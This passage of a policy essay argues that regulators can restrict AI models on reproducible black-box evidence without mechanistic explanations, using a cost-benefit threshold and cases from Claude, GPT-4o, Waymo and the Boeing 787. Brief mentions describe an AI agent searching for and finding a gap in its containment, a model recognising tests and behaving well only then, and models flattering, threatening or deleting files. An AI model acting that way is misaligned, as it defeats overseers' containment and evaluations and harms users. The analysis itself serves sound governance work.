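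Although developers may need to study a model to learn how to repair it, that is a poor reason to leave it in use in the meantime. If nobody knows how to repair the coding agent, its customers need the block on deleting files for longer. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o before it could explain why the model was flattering users.

The argument does affect how much harm a restriction can do, because one that nobody knows how to lift could last for years. That makes a false alarm worse and increases *F*. Officials can limit the harm by stating at the start what evidence would end the restriction, such as an explanation that others have checked or a long series of tests without failures under varied conditions. If a developer's earlier repairs have failed, as Waymo's did, officials should ask for more evidence.

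### The incentive to understand

Casper, Kolt and colleagues also fear that accepting black-box evidence will weaken the demand for better evidence. They argue that audit norms become "sticky", so regulators who begin with black-box audits may never require more. Some companies would welcome that. While lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Researchers without internal access also struggle to improve their tools, and weak tools make access seem less worthwhile.

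The fear is well founded for audits that clear a model, because a developer that can win approval with good transcripts has little reason to pay for further investigation. But a restriction gives the developer a reason to look for an explanation, since finding one could return the product to the market or persuade the regulator to narrow the order. If regulators needed an explanation before they could restrict a product, developers would benefit from not finding one. The presumption in the truck wheel case avoids the same problem.

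Accepting black-box evidence is also compatible with seeking more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than that.

### Arbitrary power and the developer's veto

Officials who can act on unexplained findings may also act for bad reasons. The Fable 5 order raised this concern in practice because it relied on an unpublished evaluation. *“Just” accuracy?* makes the related argument that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. A patient who doesn't get a scarce treatment can reasonably want to know why.

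A developer deserves reasons, but officials can give reasons for their decision without explaining why the model behaves as it does. An agency could state in its order that it ran 50 listed prompts on a specific version of the model, that the model wrote working attack code for 31 of them, and that three rival models wrote none. The developer could then repeat the test and dispute the result.

Reproducible tests therefore protect better against arbitrary orders than mechanistic explanations would. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a reproducibility standard for papers at a leading machine-learning conference. For example, to evaluate a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, reviewers would need the jailbreaks, the grading rules and the exact model version, some of which researchers often withhold. An agency could follow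 the same standard and show dangerous prompts only to the developer and a few vetted experts.

The US government already endorses the principle. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science," that directs federal agencies to base their decisions on reproducible, transparent science. An undisclosed evaluation does not meet that standard, whether or not the order legally covers an export-control letter.

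If a regulator needed a mechanistic explanation of a failure before restricting a model, the developer could block the restriction by refusing access to the model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators mostly get black-box access. According to Casper, Kolt and colleagues, developers have strong incentives to limit access because deeper access could reveal weaknesses and lead to legal liability.

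Legislators could remove part of this veto by requiring developers to give auditors access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for outside audits with deep, secure access to non-public information.

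Such audits would be worth having for other reasons, but requiring an explanation first would still prevent most restrictions, even if every developer cooperated. Developers have complete access to their own models and still can't explain most dangerous behavior, so auditors with the same access would seldom do better.

### The case for waiting

The dispute over explanations is part of a larger one about how much evidence AI policy needs. In 2024, several prominent researchers and investors urged governments not to commit too early. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that policymakers should pursue highly committal policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to delay new rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists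 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing, because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes. Industries can also use calls for more research to delay regulation.

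A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requirements to register models, document tests and report incidents produce the missing evidence with little burden. At worst, they expect a registration rule to make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

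Suspending or withdrawing a model is substantive, so the advocates of waiting still have a reasonable position on the heaviest restrictions after this reply. Their case is strongest when a restriction would be broad and hard to reverse and nobody has yet observed the danger. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the people harmed by the restriction have a fair complaint. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that five of the 17 authors on Bommasani's article had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but they don't make its argument wrong.

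None of this requires a mechanistic explanation. Casado's marginal risk is a comparison with a baseline, like the one Anthropic made after Amazon's report. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for research on the marginal risk of each kind of danger, and much of that research can be behavioral.

The evidence has also changed since 2024. AI hacking is no longer hypothetical after the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence on biological weapons was much thinner when Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4. Someone could consistently accept a suspension over hacking but ask for more evidence before a suspension over biological weapons.

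## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Some early restrictions turned out well and others badly, so advocates of waiting and of acting early can both cite cases that support them. The table compares twelve cases, including the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 after two battery failures.

| Case | Evidence | Claim | Baseline checked? | Restriction | Cost | How it ended | Mechanism known at start / end |
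|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Outputs from Amazon's tests | A bypass unlocks dangerous hacking abilities | Only afterward | Withdrawal | All users lost access for nearly three weeks | Lifted after Anthropic added a classifier | No / no |
| Claude Opus 4 | Capability tests | Tests can't rule out help with weapons | In part | Filters | Some blocked answers | Similar filters still in use in 2026 | No / no |
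| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face, tests of Astra | New models may break into well-defended systems | Not at issue | Two-week training halt | Delayed research | Resumed with closer monitoring | No / no |
| GPT-4o update | Complaints, early monitoring | The model flatters users and supports delusions | Informally | Rollback | Very small | OpenAI tightened its launch rules | No / training cause suspected |
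| Character.AI | News reports, regulators' questions | Open-ended chat may harm minors | No | Ban for under-18s | About two million users lost the chats | No end announced | No / no |
| Waymo | Repeated entries into closed lanes | The cars will do it again | None reported | Freeway ban | Longer trips | In force in late November 2026 | No / not disclosed |
| GM truck wheels | Owners' failure reports | The wheels are defective | Part of the court's test | Notices to owners | Small | Sent back for trial | Disputed / disputed |
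| Antidepressants | Randomized trials | They make some young people suicidal | Yes | Boxed warning | Disputed | Extended in 2007 | No / no |
| Aspirin | Case-control studies | It raises the risk of Reye's syndrome | Yes | Label, after a long delay | Small | Extended in 2003 | No / no |
| Saccharin | Rat experiments | It may cause cancer in people | Mainly in rats | Label | Needless worry, lost sales | Repealed in 2000 | No / yes |
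| Silicone implants | Case reports, missing safety data | Makers have not shown safety | Only afterward | Limited access | Lost choice, widespread fear | Approved in 2006 | No / no |
| Boeing 787 | Two battery failures | Other 787s probably share the problem | Against Boeing's forecast | Grounding | 50 aircraft idle for over three months | Lifted with a redesigned battery | No / in part |

None of these cases started with an agreed mechanistic explanation, and only saccharin had one by the end. Whether someone had checked a baseline before the restriction seems to matter more. Fable 5 and the implants were restricted before anyone made that comparison, which later removed most of the original reason for restricting them. For aspirin and antidepressants, the comparison came first, and the concern has largely held up. Saccharin is an exception, since the comparison was sound but the subjects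 were rats. Twelve well-known cases can't show how often early restrictions are right, because uneventful restrictions attract little attention.

### A rule for restricting

The inequality in the first section weighed a false alarm against a missed danger, but it didn't separate the things that make up those losses. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm if it is, *e* the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and *C* the cost of the restriction. Without a restriction, the expected loss is *pH*. With one, society pays *C* and still suffers whatever harm gets through, for an expected loss of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. Restricting is therefore better when

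*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*,

or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*eH*). This is the earlier inequality with *F* = *C* and *M* = *eH* − *C*.

Suppose the danger, if real, would do 50 times as much harm as the restriction (*H* = 50, *C* = 1), and the restriction would prevent 40% of that harm (*e* = 0.4). The restriction is then justified if the probability that the danger is real is above 1/20, or 5%. If other tools supply the same capability, *e* might fall to 0.02. Then *eH* is only 1, so even if the danger were certain to be real, the restriction would only break even. Anthropic's case against the Fable 5 order was essentially that *e* was close to zero.

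*e* depends on how much a government restricts. If five models offer the same capability and the government restricts all five, *e* could return to 0.4 while *C* rises to 5, which gives a threshold of 25%. Officials who worried about every model at the Mythos level needed to make this calculation, since restricting only one model would have achieved little.

For a dangerous propensity, *e* depends on which system users switch to. Withdrawing the coding agent that deletes files prevents most of the harm if its customers switch to a more careful agent, however many rivals are on the market. If teenagers leave Character.AI for a less cautious chatbot, *e* could be negative.

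### Evidence and explanations

Test results affect the rule's outcome by changing *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose an official gives a model a 2% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 2 to 98. A test then produces a result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 20 to 98, or a probability of about 17%, well above the 5% threshold. A result only twice as likely from a dangerous model would raise the probability to about 4%, still below the threshold.

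A second result as strong as the first would bring the probability to about 67%, but only if the two tests don't share a flaw. Clean results lower the probability in the same way, but hardly at all if a dangerous model would recognize the test and behave well.

As in the earlier inequality, a mechanistic explanation is not a separate requirement, but it can change the answer. The explanation of the rats' tumors lowered *p* for saccharin, and another explanation might raise *e* by showing where to intervene. A wrong explanation distorts the same numbers, as the theory about leaking silicone did for juries.

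### Why narrow and short restrictions need less evidence

A narrow restriction removes the use that carries most of the danger and leaves the rest. Blocking the coding agent from deleting files might prevent 36% of the harm, compared with 40% for withdrawing the agent, but cause only a tenth of the loss. The threshold therefore falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

A short restriction needs less evidence than a long one only if its share of the harm prevented is larger than its share of the cost. If harm and cost both build up evenly over a year, a one-week suspension has 1/52 of the cost but prevents only 1/52 of the harm, so the threshold stays at 5%. The threshold is lower when the harm would come early. Suppose attackers rush to exploit a newly published bypass, and half the preventable harm would occur in the first week. Suspending the model for that week would prevent 10 units of harm at a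 cost of about 0.02, so a probability of 0.2% is enough to justify it. A short restriction also tends to have less than its proportional share of the cost, because customers can wait a day or two but start replacing the product after a month.

A pause can also give people time to learn whether the danger is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the economist Alan Randall's proposal that a remedy should need less evidence at the start if it is likely to produce more evidence later. The clinical trials that supplied some women with silicone implants fit this description, but a suspension during which nobody tests anything does not.

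Reversible restrictions have a lower *C* because people can recover most of what they lost. Airlines could fly their parked 787s again. A teenager who suddenly loses a chatbot companion, or a small company whose product depended on a suspended model, may not recover as easily.

### What should end a restriction: the Boeing 787

On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. According to the Associated Press (2013), Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declared the aircraft safe four days later. On January 16 a second battery failed during an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the 787 that day, and regulators in other countries followed.

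Two failures would be a small number for a common aircraft, but the 787 was new. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Boston fire, states that Boeing had estimated a battery cell would vent, or release hot gas, about once in 10 million flight hours, and that the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures by then would have been well under 1 in 10,000. Officials could therefore see that the estimate was wrong before they knew why the batteries had failed.

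The FAA's grounding order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), was an "interim action" with no end date, and the agency acknowledged that the cause was still under investigation. Before flying again, airlines had to modify the battery system or take other action using a method that an FAA manager approved, but the order did not specify one. A commentator for the aviation news service AIN considered the grounding prudent but criticized the order for naming no repair or inspection.

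The standards LaHood publicly set for lifting the order were even less useful. According to Fox News' *Boeing 787 Dreamliner jets grounded following incidents involving battery failures*, he promised that authorities would be "1,000 percent sure" the aircraft was safe before lifting it, a standard no evidence could meet. The following week, New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that he said they needed to "get to the bottom of" the battery problems before the 787 could return to service.

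Boeing and the FAA never found out what made the 787's batteries short-circuit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013) explains that they knew how a short circuit in one cell spread to the others, but not what caused it. The committee's staff wrote that Boeing had narrowed the possible causes to four or five. Professional Engineering's *Root cause of Boeing battery problems to remain unknown* puts the number at 80 and quotes a Boeing executive as saying the company might never know the right one.

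Boeing therefore designed a repair that would work whichever cause was the real one. It changed the cells to make short circuits less likely and insulated them so that a failure in one would not spread to the others. It also put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries hot gas outside the aircraft. The FAA approved the design in April after tests, and all 50 aircraft had returned to service by early June.

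In January 2014 a cell overheated in another parked 787. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that the damage had not spread to the rest of the battery, which could still have powered the aircraft in flight. The Japanese investigators couldn't isolate the cause either. They concluded that the containment had worked but still asked Boeing to make the cells more reliable.

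In the rule's terms, the repair mainly reduced *H*. Batteries could still fail, and one did within a year, but a failure was much less likely to endanger the aircraft. The FAA was right to lift the grounding on that basis. If it had insisted on finding the root cause first, the 787 would have stayed grounded at least until the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2014, and probably for good, because the investigators did not find one.

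An AI developer could likewise ask to lift a restriction by showing that a model's failures can no longer do much damage. An FAA official told the House committee that the agency requires manufacturers to assume a failure and design the aircraft to land safely anyway. An AI developer could assume that its agent will misuse any access it has, and test whether the barriers around the agent hold. The comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a battery, may search for a gap in its barriers and find one, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. Engineers can also deliberately short-circuit a cell under the worst conditions, but nobody knows how to produce a model's worst behavior on demand. Capable red teams therefore need to attack an AI system's containment repeatedly, especially after the model improves.

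The 787 returned to service within months, partly because Boeing had the money and a strong motive to end the grounding, and the FAA worked closely with the company. Other "temporary" limits last for years. An official who lifts a limit too early takes the blame for the next accident, while few people notice the harm from keeping it too long. The reasons for a limit can also change, as they did with implants. An expiration date would force officials to justify renewing a limit with current evidence, but a dangerous product could return if an agency missed the deadline.

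### The precautionary principle

Many environmental agreements include a precautionary principle, which favors acting before the science is settled. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, which Daniel Steel quotes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

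Critics, notably the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, say the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. On a weak reading, it tells people not to wait for complete certainty, which hardly anyone would do anyway. On a strong reading, it requires precautions against every plausible serious danger, but precautions have dangers of their own. People often overlook this because they fixate on one threat at a time.

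The Character.AI ban illustrates Sunstein's point. A rule prohibiting anything that might lead a teenager to self-harm would prohibit open-ended chat with a companion bot. It would also prohibit the ban, since a bioethicist warned that losing the chatbots could put some young people at risk.

Steel's version of the principle avoids this contradiction. Its most basic part is the constraint that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. Within that constraint, officials specify a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution, all of which they can adjust to the case. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

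The rule against anything that might lead to self-harm fails the consistency test when officials use it to justify a sudden ban. Blocking replies that encourage self-harm would be easier to defend and probably more efficient, provided that the filter doesn't end every conversation that mentions suicide.

Steel's principle fits the decision rule fairly well, with some tension. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that he wants to rule out relying only on cost-benefit analysis, which supports a precaution only if its expected benefits can be shown to exceed its costs. An official who refused to act without a precise value of *p* would be making the mistake Steel has in mind, but a rough range is often enough. If the threshold is 0.1% and informed estimates run from 1% to 20%, the official can act without settling the disagreement.

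Another version of the principle gives mechanisms a larger role. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, a 2017 paper, quotes a rule for phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism". This rule requires much less than a mechanistic explanation, because the mechanism only has to be plausible. It could justify restricting an AI model that had never misbehaved, based on a theory about how it might.

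### How much evidence is enough

Steel also draws on the argument from inductive risk, which the philosopher Richard Rudner stated in 1953 and Heather Douglas has developed more recently. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. According to the argument, that decision should depend partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

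Some critics object that this confuses accepting a hypothesis with acting on it, since a scientist could report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Defenders reply that researchers make such judgments at every step, before they have a probability to report. For example, an evaluator who grades an AI model's transcripts has to decide whether an ambiguous reply counts as encouraging self-harm. A narrower definition reduces the risk of a false alarm but increases the risk of missing a danger.

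Evaluators can't avoid these choices, as the defenders say, but they risk counting the same harm twice. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this objection to Steel, whose principle applies to the science, the choice of decision rule and the decision itself. As in the dispute over the blackmail experiments, the size of the harm belongs in *H*, not in *p*. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting results under more than one definition. If 6 of 100 replies clearly encourage self-harm and 14 more are ambiguous, they can report a range of 6% to 20% and let the official weigh the harm.

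### Where the rule fails

Sometimes nobody can give even a rough range for *p* or list the possible harms. An early estimate of *H* for OpenAI's long-running model, for example, might have left out the failures of July 2026. One alternative is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this is a poor general rule. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

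The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the threats are realistic, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. A filter on instructions for biological weapons comes close to meeting these conditions. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use for work does not, because those people care a great deal about what they would lose.

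The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Stricter filters on Fable 5 hinder programmers but might protect anyone from hackers. A restriction can pass the test and still be unfair to a small group that loses heavily, such as teenagers who relied on a chatbot. Exemptions can help, like the one Anthropic offered to people with a legitimate need for Opus 4 without its filters. A developer that decides alone has reason to restrict too little, since it bears all the losses from a restriction but only part of the harm from a dangerous product. Steel treats decisions like this, in which an influential party gains now and the harm is uncertain or distant, as typical cases for precaution.

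Finally, biased evaluators can get almost any answer by adjusting the four numbers. Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Its suppliers did the formal analyses and tests, Boeing reviewed them, and some of the engineers acting for the FAA were Boeing employees. According to the NTSB, the estimate relied on about 14,000 industrial cells with no reported failures, but the supplier's analysis did not compare the use of those cells with the intended use of the aircraft's cells. The supplier had also driven a nail through one cell of a preproduction battery to see whether a short circuit would spread, and it did not.

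Japan's safety board later concluded that the test had not properly simulated conditions on the aircraft, according to Reuters' *Lack of appropriate tests may have caused Dreamliner battery overheating* (2014). Boeing replied that it had followed the industry standard. NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing this flaw in the design.

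The NTSB recommended that the FAA bring in independent experts early when it certifies new technology. An official deciding whether to restrict an AI system could likewise ask outside experts to estimate *p* and *e* before they learn which answer the developer or the government prefers. If their estimates would reverse the decision, the official should order another test and, in the meantime, choose a restriction that is easy to lift.
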